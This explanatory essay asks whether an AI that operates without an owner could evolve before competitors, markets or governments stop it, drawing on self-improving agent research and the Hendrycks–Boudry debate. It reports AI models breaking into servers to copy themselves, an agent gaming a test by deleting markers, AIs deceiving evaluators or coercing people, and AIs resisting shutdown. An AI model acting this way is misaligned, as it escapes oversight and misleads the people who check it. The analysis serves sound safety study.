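# Would an independent AI have time to evolve under competitive and political pressure?

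## What would it mean for an AI to be independent and to have time to evolve?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that runs only where someone has supplied chips, electricity and a way to pay for both. Companies supply these for the large language models behind today's chatbots. Many of these models now work as agents. A user or a firm gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, and it carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. An independent AI goes further and keeps running and acting without an owner's direction, although it may still depend on power, chips and services that people provide.

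Whether such an AI could eventually do without people altogether depends on time as well as ability. It would have to adapt to operating without an owner, secure income and hardware, and eventually run the mines, power plants, chip factories and robots it depends on. Meanwhile, rival AI systems could overtake it, markets could price it out, and governments could switch it off.

### Butler's machines

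The worry is older than the computer. In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand and future novelist, wrote to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* under the name Cellarius. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he treated machines as a new kingdom of life and suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He was struck most by the "gigantic strides" of machinery compared with the slow progress of living things.

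Butler also held that machines depended on people to build, feed and repair them. If mankind died out, he thought, machines would fare at least as badly as people would without animals. He expected this dependence to last until machines could reproduce, which people would help them do out of self-interest. He called the outcome "simply a question of time". He urged his readers to destroy every machine at once, and said that anyone who called this impossible had proved it was already too late.

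Butler recalled in a later preface that this letter was the first part he wrote of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the chapters titled "The Book of the Machines", a professor persuades the Erewhonians to give up machinery. He fears how fast machines are improving, rather than the machines of his day. They have come so far in a few centuries, compared with the millions of years behind living creatures, that he sees no security in their present weakness and thinks it safest to stop them early. The Erewhonians keep only machinery that has been in use for more than 271 years, a figure they reach through a series of compromises, and ban all further invention.

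Butler was writing satire, and he didn't estimate how long the machines needed or how long people had to act. Modern writers have at least divided the process into stages.

### Degrees of independence

The nearest stage is software that acts without an owner on rented computers. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and allocating resources, with no ongoing human participation. They sort the way there into four levels:

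- **Level 1.** A human sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by stopping a process or revoking its credentials.
- **Level 2.** The agent holds its own money, and its expected revenue at least covers its costs: running the model, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. It still sits on one host, so whoever controls that host can turn it off, however full its wallet.
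- **Level 3.** The agent rents new machines and restarts itself on them. Its line survives as long as new copies start up faster than others take them down.
- **Level 4.** The agent also rewrites its own tools and strategies as platforms change their rules and old sources of profit dry up.

Some developers are deliberately working towards this. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes the Automaton, which its creator announced in February 2026. It starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, pays its own running costs, stops when the wallet is empty and can spend profits on a copy of itself. Agents on a platform called iLands must also pay for their computing, and 173 had gone dormant by September 2026 after their money ran out, according to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för "överlevnad"*. The company behind iLands counted over 89,000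 agents there in early October, but those still active are not necessarily earning a living. One of them, Wren, logged on 29 September that it had resources for five more days and had not yet earned anything.

A wallet alone gives an agent little independence. The agent can make payments without a person's approval, but the administrators of its servers can still shut it down, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. Other designs aim to reduce the deployer's control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate their cryptographic keys inside a sealed part of a processor, so that not even the deployer can extract the keys or sign in their place. However, this does not prevent someone from cutting the processor's power.

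The fact that an AI acts without an owner's direction does not determine who legally owns it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) distinguishes AI that people can trace to a creator from AI that they cannot. For code on a large provider's servers, it leans towards giving ownership to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody. Such a rule would give people an incentive to capture a stray AI, which might shorten its time at large.

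An AI population closer to independence would run its own affairs but still need human labour. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and said she would like researchers to track that number as it shrinks. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to sustain the AI systems.

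Cotra described the extreme case, in which an AI directs a thousand unskilled workers through earpieces and sees through cameras on their heads. Lee accepted that an AI could run a society this way, at least in theory, a decade or more before robots could replace the workers. But he thought a thousand workers would be too few, because the jobs that machines cannot finish are scattered across the world. If an AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Even where robots do 99% of a task, the remaining 1% adds up over a whole economy. Lee's objection seems right for today's supply chains, and an AI would need a much more compact industry to avoid the problem.

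### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

An AI population is self-sufficient when it needs no people. Cotra defined this in January 2026, in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, as "a set of AI systems along with enabling physical infrastructure" that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if all people died at once. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. "Indefinitely" means until the population nears hard physical limits. Cotra expects that such AIs would also train much more capable successors, but she leaves this out of the definition to keep the threshold minimal.

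Ability alone is not enough to pass the test, because it supposes that people vanish from the world as it stands. Suppose AI systems could run every power plant through robots, but people still did the building and the repairs. If those people died, the AIs would have to make robots to do that work before the grid failed, and they might not manage it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had earlier proposed a similar test for artificial general intelligence. According to Coinlive, his test is whether an AI that someone has uploaded into a robot body could carry on civilisation if all humans disappeared. Cotra's definition instead requires that enough robot bodies already exist or that the AIs can make them in time.

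Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate themselves as soon as AI can do the work, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair, though he would not be surprised to see the necessary intelligence within a decade. Cotra believes self-sufficiency is likely within ten years, and her disagreement with Lee on this is largely about how long it takes to build things.

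A machine civilisation is a self-sufficient population that also grows, repairs and redesigns its whole industrial base over the long run. It would need new science to find more energy and raw materials as the old sources ran out, cope with heat and pollution from its factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

Cotra proposed a scale for the cases in between in a later post in Planned Obsolescence. It measures how much output an industry would lose without people. Today, every major sector would lose 100%. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can produce anything at all, *parity* when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Adequacy in making chips and power is not enough for self-sufficiency. If machines alone made chips more slowly than old chips failed, the industry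 would be adequate but the AI population would still shrink.

### What "evolve" can mean

In the strict biological sense, a population evolves by natural selection, which *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) breaks down into replication, heredity, variation and selection. Copies of an AI differ slightly and pass on their differences, and the versions that get more computing time leave more copies, whether or not anybody intended it. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what gets copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment determines what gets copied.

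*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) restates a classic theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher about how fast selection raises average fitness. A program's fitness is the number of copies it leaves. If copying is exact, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. For example, if half the programs in a population leave one copy and half leave three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation averages 2.5. The gains end when only the three-copy programs remain. Further gains require new variation, which in nature comes from random mutations, most of them harmful.

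An AI that redesigns itself or its successors could improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. It could also pass on traits it acquired while running, as a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains. Humanist Perspectives' *Machine Evolution* uses "technoselection" for a future in which machines shape their own development, and notes that designed change is fast partly because designers can compare many solutions before anyone builds one. Harris adds that a descendant might have little in common with its parent after one generation.

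Speed does not guarantee progress, however. Harris proved that fitness need not rise in his model, since a program may design worse successors. It does rise to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper bound and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Qu and colleagues also observe that attempts at self-improvement can damage abilities an agent already had. Finally, Harris's model assumes that people control which programs receive computing resources, and an independent AI would have escaped that control.

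"Evolve" can also refer loosely to the growth of an industrial base. Cotra expects a self-sufficient AI population to grow first by improving its software, so that it can run more copies on the chips it has. Once those gains run out, adding copies requires mining more quartz, making more silicon wafers and chips, and constructing new buildings and power sources. An AI might therefore have ample time to evolve its software but far too little to expand its industrial base.

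### Required time and available time

Whether an independent AI reaches each stage depends on two durations. The required time is how long it needs to get there, for example to cover its costs or to replace its own chips. The available time is how long it has before competitors, markets or governments overtake it, cut off its resources or shut it down. The AI reaches the stage if the required time is shorter. Qu and colleagues' condition for Level 3, that copies must start up faster than they are removed, is the same comparison on a smaller scale.

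The required time depends largely on doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate *g*, doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*, so a rate of 0.69 a year means one doubling a year. Cotra gives the example of a robot industry that makes 1,000 robots this year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after. Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, so after a decade this industry would make more than a million robots a year. The same growth would take five years if output doubled every six months, or twenty if it doubled every two years. The upper limit on such growth is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it produces.

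Lee cautioned against reading too much into a production curve. A robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out adds little to the workforce. The number of working machines, after breakdowns, has to double.

The time available also depends on how quickly rivals double their output. Suppose a rival also starts at 1,000 robots a year but doubles its output every six months. After five years, the rival makes about a million a year and the slower industry makes 32,000. Although the slower industry has grown throughout, it has lost its place in any market where the two bid for the same chips, energy and minerals.

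### Breaking away, or being built

An AI could become independent by breaking away from its owners. It would probably start small, on rented or stolen machines. In an experiment that Palisade Research published in May 2026, AI models broke into vulnerable servers and installed working copies of themselves, as Playtech reported in *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*. That was a test environment, and outside one such an AI would face opposition. In the *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, governments build systems to monitor computing power and leading AI companies help to suppress the runaway AIs. The most harmful ones are eliminated first, and the others lack the computing power to improve themselves much. The scenario doesn't prove what would happen, but it shows why competition and politics both shorten the time such an AI would have to evolve.

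The other route to independence doesn't require the AI to escape. Companies automate chip factories, power plants and mines because it is profitable, until the industry could keep running without the people who built it. Competition speeds this up, since each firm that automates pressures others to follow and investors supply the capital. Governments might speed it up too. Cotra expects every country to rely wholly on an automated military by the time AI reaches supremacy in its own production. A government that wanted to stop at that point would have to switch off its own defences, a trap similar to the one Butler described in 1863.

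The routes can also combine. Cotra allows that misaligned AIs (those whose goals conflict with people's) might manipulate or coerce humans into building the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. An AI that broke away from a largely automated industry would have far less left to build than one that escaped onto a few rented servers. The moment when AIs stop needing people may be hard to spot, because Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

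## How fast could AI systems evolve as software?

Software could change faster than any other part of an AI population, because a new version of a program needs no new factory. These changes count as evolution by natural selection only under the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: variation, heredity and differences in copying success.

### Do AI systems meet the conditions?

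AI systems meet the heredity condition easily. A copied model file matches the original bit for bit, and a copied agent can include much more than its model. According to Rana and Singh, the things that could persist from one copy to the next include prompts (the written instructions an agent starts from), memories, adapters (small add-on modules that adjust a model's behaviour), tools, code and policies.

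Computers detect and correct copying errors, so a thousand copies of a program are normally identical and selection has no differences to act on. Variation has to come from changes to an agent's instructions or memory, the code around its model, or the model itself.

Some AI versions also get copied more than others, but mainly because people choose between them. Developers keep the version that scores best and users download the one they prefer, which is the breeder scenario. In tests, AI systems have also copied themselves without a human deciding that they should, including in Palisade Research's server break-ins. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, also cite models that replicated themselves without an explicit instruction. They concede that such copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

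Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built an experiment that meets all three conditions. Twenty agents answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were reworded versions of the most profitable survivors' prompts. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback.

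Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where mistakes were expensive. Where tokens were expensive, output per answer fell by about half and accuracy fell to 10%, as prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" became dominant. These changes took only about 19 replacements per run in the first market and 49 in the second. In a third set of runs, the experimenters removed agents at random, and accuracy still rose to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but part of the rise to 94% may have come from the rewriting model, which seems to make prompts more thorough. The fall to 10% went in the opposite direction, so it is clearer evidence of selection.

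The experiment shows that selection can change AI behaviour within a few dozen copies, without any agent planning it. People still wrote the payment rules, supplied the model and did all the removing and copying.

### What each kind of change costs

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts self-improving systems by the layer they modify: the prompt, stored memories and skills, the code around the model, or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Some layers take far more resources to modify than others.

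Rewriting a prompt takes one call to a model and a few seconds. All 30 runs of the market experiment, which included 15,000 answers, produced a few million tokens of output in total. Adding to memory takes even less time and computation, because an agent can write notes while it works. In Continual Harness, a system Rana and Singh cite, an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run.

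Testing a change to the surrounding code costs much more than writing it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that one two-week run cost $22,000. The run produced 80 new versions of a coding agent, or about one every four hours at $275 each.

A model's weights can be changed in several ways, at very different costs. Merging combines the weights of two or more closely related models. It needs no training, so most of the expense is in testing the result. Training an adapter costs more, and training a whole model costs vastly more. Engineers commonly estimate that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. By that rule, training an adapter for a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes at most 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is about four chip-hours if a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or $8 at an assumed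 price of $2 per chip-hour. Training the whole model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes a million times as many operations, which would occupy 10,000 chips for 17 days and cost about $8 million.

An independent AI with little money could therefore afford to experiment with prompts, memory, code, merges and adapters, but would struggle to train a new model.

### How long a better variant takes to spread

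Suppose an edit produces a variant that leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals, and that it begins as one program in a million. The ratio of the variant to its rivals starts at 10⁻⁶ and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The variant equals its rivals in number after *t* generations, when 1.1ᵗ = 10⁶. This gives *t* = ln(10⁶) / ln(1.1), or about 145 generations.

The time this takes depends on the length of a generation. Copying a program may take only minutes, but it must also get hold of a machine for its next copy to run on. At one day per generation, the variant needs about five months, and at one week it needs 2.8 years. The size of the advantage matters just as much:

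| Copying advantage per generation | Generations to parity | At one day each | At one week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,390 | 3.8 years | 27 years |
| 10% | 145 | 5 months | 2.8 years |
| 100% | 20 | 20 days | 20 weeks |

The starting share matters less. A variant that starts at one in a thousand still needs half as long as one that starts at one in a million. With a 10% advantage, the variant that starts at one in a million spends 97 of its 145 generations reaching 1% of the population. Even at one generation a day, anyone monitoring the population would see little change for about the first three months.

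The calculation also leaves out bad luck. If the variant begins as a single program, and the number of copies each program leaves varies randomly around an average of 1.1 (a Poisson distribution), its line has a more than 80% chance of dying out. The same useful edit might therefore have to appear several times before it spreads. The calculation also assumes that the rivals stay the same for the whole period, which favors the variant if they are being edited too.

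### Why digital evolution could outpace biology

The figure of 145 generations applies to a population in which a variant can spread only by making more copies of itself than the others do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI systems to have faster methods, which *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes in some detail.

AI systems could pass on what they learn, a process biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. An agent that works out how to use an unfamiliar payment system could save the method in its memory or train it into an adapter, and every later copy would start with that skill.

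AI systems could also borrow from unrelated systems, much as bacteria can pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from another lineage that has already evolved it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model could work out which function it needs to survive and copy itself, then find public code that performs it. Merging models would let AI systems combine useful changes from different lineages.

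Finally, an AI can design its changes: it can read its error logs, form a view of what went wrong and edit that part.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, put numbers on the difference. In their model, the environment changes suddenly, so that a new behaviour becomes the best one and only one individual in 10,000 already has it. Everyone else grows more slowly than they could. Lo and Zhao then counted the generations it took to eliminate 99% of this lost growth, averaging over 200,000 simulated histories:

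- With natural selection alone, it took 145 generations. The well-adapted minority had to outgrow everyone else.
- With inherited learning, it took 22. The others closed 10% of the remaining gap to the best behaviour in each generation and passed on the improvement.
- With self-directed search as well, it took 6.2. In each generation, the others also tried out one new variant, which closed a random share of the gap, up to half, before they learned.

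The first figure matches the earlier calculation by coincidence, since the two use different starting shares and growth advantages. For the second, closing 10% of the gap each generation leaves about a tenth of it after 22 generations. Lost growth shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, so about 1% of the lost growth remains.

The ratios between these figures depend on the learning and search rates Lo and Zhao chose. If learning closed less than about 8% of the gap per generation, it would no longer beat natural selection in the long run. Their model also makes search unusually reliable, because every new variant moves in the right direction and an outside evaluator always picks the best. Their more robust finding is that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the right behaviour is rare enough, and never succeeds if nobody has it, while learning can succeed even if nobody has it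 at the start.

Trying more variants per generation speeds up evolution, with diminishing returns. Trying ten instead of one cut the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9. A well-funded developer can test its variants at the same time. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI running about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. An independent AI on a few rented servers might have to test its variants one after another, which would make each generation longer and offset some of the speedup.

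### Tierra and Avida

Programs have evolved inside computers for more than 30 years. The ecologist Tom Ray designed Tierra, a simulated computer in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long, and had the computer make occasional random errors, but he set no goal for the programs. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. According to The Brighter Side of News, hosts then evolved resistance, other programs began to exploit the parasites, and cheats invaded groups of cooperating programs.

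Avida, a later system, keeps each program in its own protected memory and rewards programs for performing logical operations. In an experiment that Richard Lenski and colleagues published in 2003, 23 of 50 populations evolved the most complex operation when simpler ones also earned rewards, but none of 50 did when only the most complex one earned a reward.

Tierra is therefore the better evidence that digital evolution can run without human goals. But its programs adapted only to conditions inside Tierra, on a computer that Ray provided. Avida's programs evolved something closer to a useful skill, but they depended on people to reward the intermediate steps.

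### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name partly from a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI agents, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. They started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A separate model read the logs of the parent's failures and suggested an improvement, and the parent edited its own code to add it. The new agent joined the archive if it still worked and could edit code.

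After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In a comparison run where the first agent made all the edits, so improved agents never edited others, the SWE-bench score reached only 39%. In another, where the system kept only the latest agent and no archive, it reached 23%. The archive helped because some of the best agents descended from versions that had scored worse than their parents.

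Self-editing was also wasteful, since only 51% of the new agents kept the basic ability to edit code. Lo and Zhao, by contrast, assume that every variant is an improvement. Good scores could also mislead. Lo and Zhao describe an agent that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

People chose the benchmarks for this process, wrote the rules for selecting parents and paid for the computing. The underlying models did not change during the run.

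*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two successors that loosened some of these limits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well whole branches of the agents' family tree perform, instead of judging each agent only by its own score. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a task, so it needs no separate evolutionary run.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, also made the improvement procedure editable. This helped outside programming, where being good at the task doesn't make an agent better at rewriting itself. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, while the new system reached 0.71. Some of that gain came from correcting the format of the answers, which was the only reason the first agent scored zero. The improved procedures also carried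 over to a new task, grading mathematics. Agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics were much better at producing agents for it, while the original improvement procedure made almost no progress in 50 rounds. People still chose the models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting parents.

The tests can evolve too. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators change along with the agents they score, although the goal stays fixed within each stage of the search. This let the system improve at tasks such as writing papers and proofs, which a fixed benchmark can't score directly. It's a step towards an AI that needs fewer human-written tests, although the researchers still designed how the goal could change.

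The best evidence on pace comes from AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI and described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In this system, one agent repeatedly rewrote the code of a second agent, which carried out AI engineering tasks. The system kept a rewrite only if it did better on hidden tests with the same budget. In eight days, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, about one every 27 hours. The second agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

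Improvements could still slow down over time. For them to speed up, improved agents must also become better at making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by comparing an improved agent with the human-built agent when each was in charge of the rewriting. Over three 50-step runs each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The result was inconclusive with so few runs, and more would have been too expensive. AIDE² shows that an agent can improve its own code within days, but provides no good evidence yet that each improvement speeds up the next.

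An independent AI would need substitutes for the tests in these experiments. Its bank balance is an obvious candidate, because the money comes from outside and the AI can't increase it just by grading itself generously. The market experiment suggests that such a signal would be enough to drive selection. It also suggests that the AI would evolve towards whatever its customers paid for, including cheap wrong answers if nobody checked them.

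### New capabilities and the cost of training

None of these self-rewriting agents retrained its own model. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the scripts used for training, but they left this for future work because training takes so much computing power. The 145-generation calculation is also incomplete, because it covers only the time a better variant takes to spread once it exists, not the wait for one to appear. If an AI needs an ability that its model lacks, prompt edits may never be enough. The $8 million training run in the earlier example would cost more than 350 times as much as a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and a population on rented servers would have to raise that money first.

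It's hard to say how much such a population could improve through cheaper edits. The large jump from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench came entirely from better use of the same model. But Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that most attempts at autonomous self-improvement level off quickly. In one well-known method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Without reliable outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Retraining models on their own output also risks model collapse, in which each generation learns from the previous one's text and loses more of the variety in the original data.

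The mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines at least as complex. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that an AI might cross a similar threshold once it can represent and simulate its own workings well enough to choose its own modifications. This is a hypothesis, and nobody knows how to measure where the threshold would be. If it's right, software evolution could be slow for a long time and then speed up sharply.

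Training costs matter much less when companies build an automated industry on purpose, because they can pay for training as part of their normal business and use each new model to help develop the next. An AI that has broken away from its owners would probably have to download open-weight models that others have trained. Its earlier adaptations might well survive the switch to a new model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model in the best agent from their SWE-bench run with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks. The agent the run started with solved 19% using the same new model. An independent AI could therefore upgrade within days of a new release, at almost no cost. But it would have to wait for somebody to publish the model, and its rivals could download it on the same day.

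## Does competition push AI towards independence or keep it dependent?

An AI that breaks away from its owners has to compete with AI systems that companies train, host and defend. Companies also compete with each other, as do states, and this affects how much authority they give their own systems. AI could become independent without escaping if owners gain by removing human supervision, but it might stay dependent, however capable it gets, if they gain by building products that follow instructions.

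### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition pushes AI out of human control. In his account, a company that hands work to a cheaper, faster AI gains on companies that don't. Managers check the AI's output carefully at first, but after months or years without having to correct it, they drop the checks to save money. They then replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and give the AI bank accounts, control of other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Armies do much the same for fear of falling behind their rivals.

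Selection then acts on the AI systems, because they vary, pass on traits and spread at different rates. Hendrycks's definition of inheritance requires only that successors resemble their predecessors, so a company that imitates a rival's successful agent spreads that agent's traits without copying any files. The argument therefore doesn't require AI systems that can copy themselves.

Finally, Hendrycks argues that selection favours "selfish" systems, meaning those that spread their own traits at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second agent will often earn more. A company will also hesitate to switch off an AI that is involved in all its daily operations, whereas it can easily switch off one that does an isolated job. Among animals, cooperation evolves mostly between relatives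 or between partners who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AIs that are unrelated to them and better at everything.

The point about entangled systems is the most relevant to independence, but one of Hendrycks's own examples weakens it. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites worked only with it. Users still left for Google Chrome, and Microsoft released the browser's final version in 2022. Being hard to remove may have kept Internet Explorer in use for longer, but it didn't stop a better competitor from replacing it.

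### AI as a domesticated animal

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He argues that AI evolves using a minimal definition that also covers a farmer choosing which cows to breed. But his argument that AI will become selfish requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

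They build on the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how accurately parents pass on their traits, whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck, and whether small changes in design bring small changes in success. Most organisms score highly on all of these. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and compete but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they multiply without mutating.

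Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers make large, deliberate changes to AI systems, borrow ideas from unrelated product lines and decide which models to release. This makes AI development much more like breeding than like evolution in the wild.

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Breeders made most dogs gentle and obedient by killing the ones that attacked people, or at least not letting them reproduce. But they bred some dogs to be aggressive, and an army could likewise breed AI systems for killing, so a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe.

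A competitive market can also select for good behaviour. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, extends the point to rival states, arguing that even a hostile government wants weapons that attack the targets it chooses and has no use for an AI that might turn on its makers.

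The comparison with airlines works best for failures that customers can see and blame on the seller, such as a plane crash. It works less well for a company's slow loss of the staff who could do its purchasing without AI. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge other differences. Regulators know the main ways a nuclear reactor can fail, while a general-purpose AI could fail in countless ways. Engineers also understand aircraft far better than they understand the inner workings of neural networks. They compare this limited understanding to that of crop breeders before genetics, when a new potato variety sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

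They are right that neither difference makes selection blind, so we can't infer from competition that AI will become selfish as long as people do the choosing. But competition can still encourage delegation, because customers may want agents that are obedient and also need no supervision, and competition can produce such agents.

Boudry and Friederich concede Hendrycks's point that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time, the survivors could seek dominance and resist being switched off. They can't rule out an accidental release, or somebody staging such a contest on purpose. But they add that intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. In that case, much would depend on the goals the AIs had when they escaped.

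House cats are only partly domesticated, because people feed them but most cats choose their own mates. An AI that supported itself by selling services would be in a similar position. Its customers would decide which versions made money, but the AI would decide when to copy itself, so customers might keep it useful without being able to stop it spreading.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry described two scenarios in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS): a breeder scenario, which corresponds to domestication, and an ecosystem scenario, which corresponds to going feral. They consider the breeder's control over AI much less secure than a farmer's control over animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers selected animals for traits that didn't affect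 people's ability to control them. Developers, however, select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape. An AI might not need to be very intelligent to do this, since the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence.

They also objected that nobody has overall control of open-weight models. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Imperfect attempts to stop AI from copying itself could also backfire, much as antibiotics promote resistant bacteria.

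How far control backfires depends on how fast the programs copy themselves. Suppose each program makes five copies per generation and defenders delete 90% of them. On average half a copy survives, so the population halves each generation. A variant that loses only 80% of its copies keeps one on average, so its numbers hold steady. Starting at one in a million, the variant would match the ordinary programs in number after about 20 generations, but by then a million ordinary programs would have dwindled to about one, and the variant could easily have died out by chance. If each program made ten copies instead, the ordinary programs would hold steady and the variant would double every generation. Imperfect control is therefore most dangerous when the programs can copy themselves at least as fast as defenders delete them.

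Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS that condensed his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* A version for general readers, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, had appeared in Quillette in May. He argued that the danger isn't near, because people still fully control how AI reproduces. Having many breeders doesn't make selection blind. Medieval farmers developed crops without a central plan, and dog breeds diverged because people's tastes differed. If criminals select AI for attacks, the harm comes from human intentions.

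Boudry also denies that intelligence brings a desire to escape. His example is chess programs, which beat every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. The example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves in a game, while an agent with a bank account and access to servers has many ways to surprise its owner. He finds it plausible that some AI will go feral one day. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping the defenders and neither side winning permanently.

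Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July that people can judge an increasingly complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, largely accepts this, but points out that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genes.

That doesn't address rare failures. To be 95% confident that an AI fails catastrophically in fewer than one task in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a catastrophic failure. If the AI did 100 million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 100 catastrophic failures a day. Every copy of a model also shares the same flaws, unlike dogs, which differ from one another.

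The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deception could give AI systems leverage over people and help them acquire the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate human writing. A moth's false markings help its genes to spread, but he sees no comparable benefit from deception for a deployed model.

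Boudry has a good case that this behaviour doesn't reveal a drive to survive. But developers keep the versions that score well, and an evaluator who can be fooled will sometimes reward a version that fools them, so developers could select for deception by accident. Boudry replies that companies retrain models that deceive, but they can do so only when they notice the deception. This supports a weaker version of the authors' point, that deception undermines developers' control even if the AI has no plans of its own.

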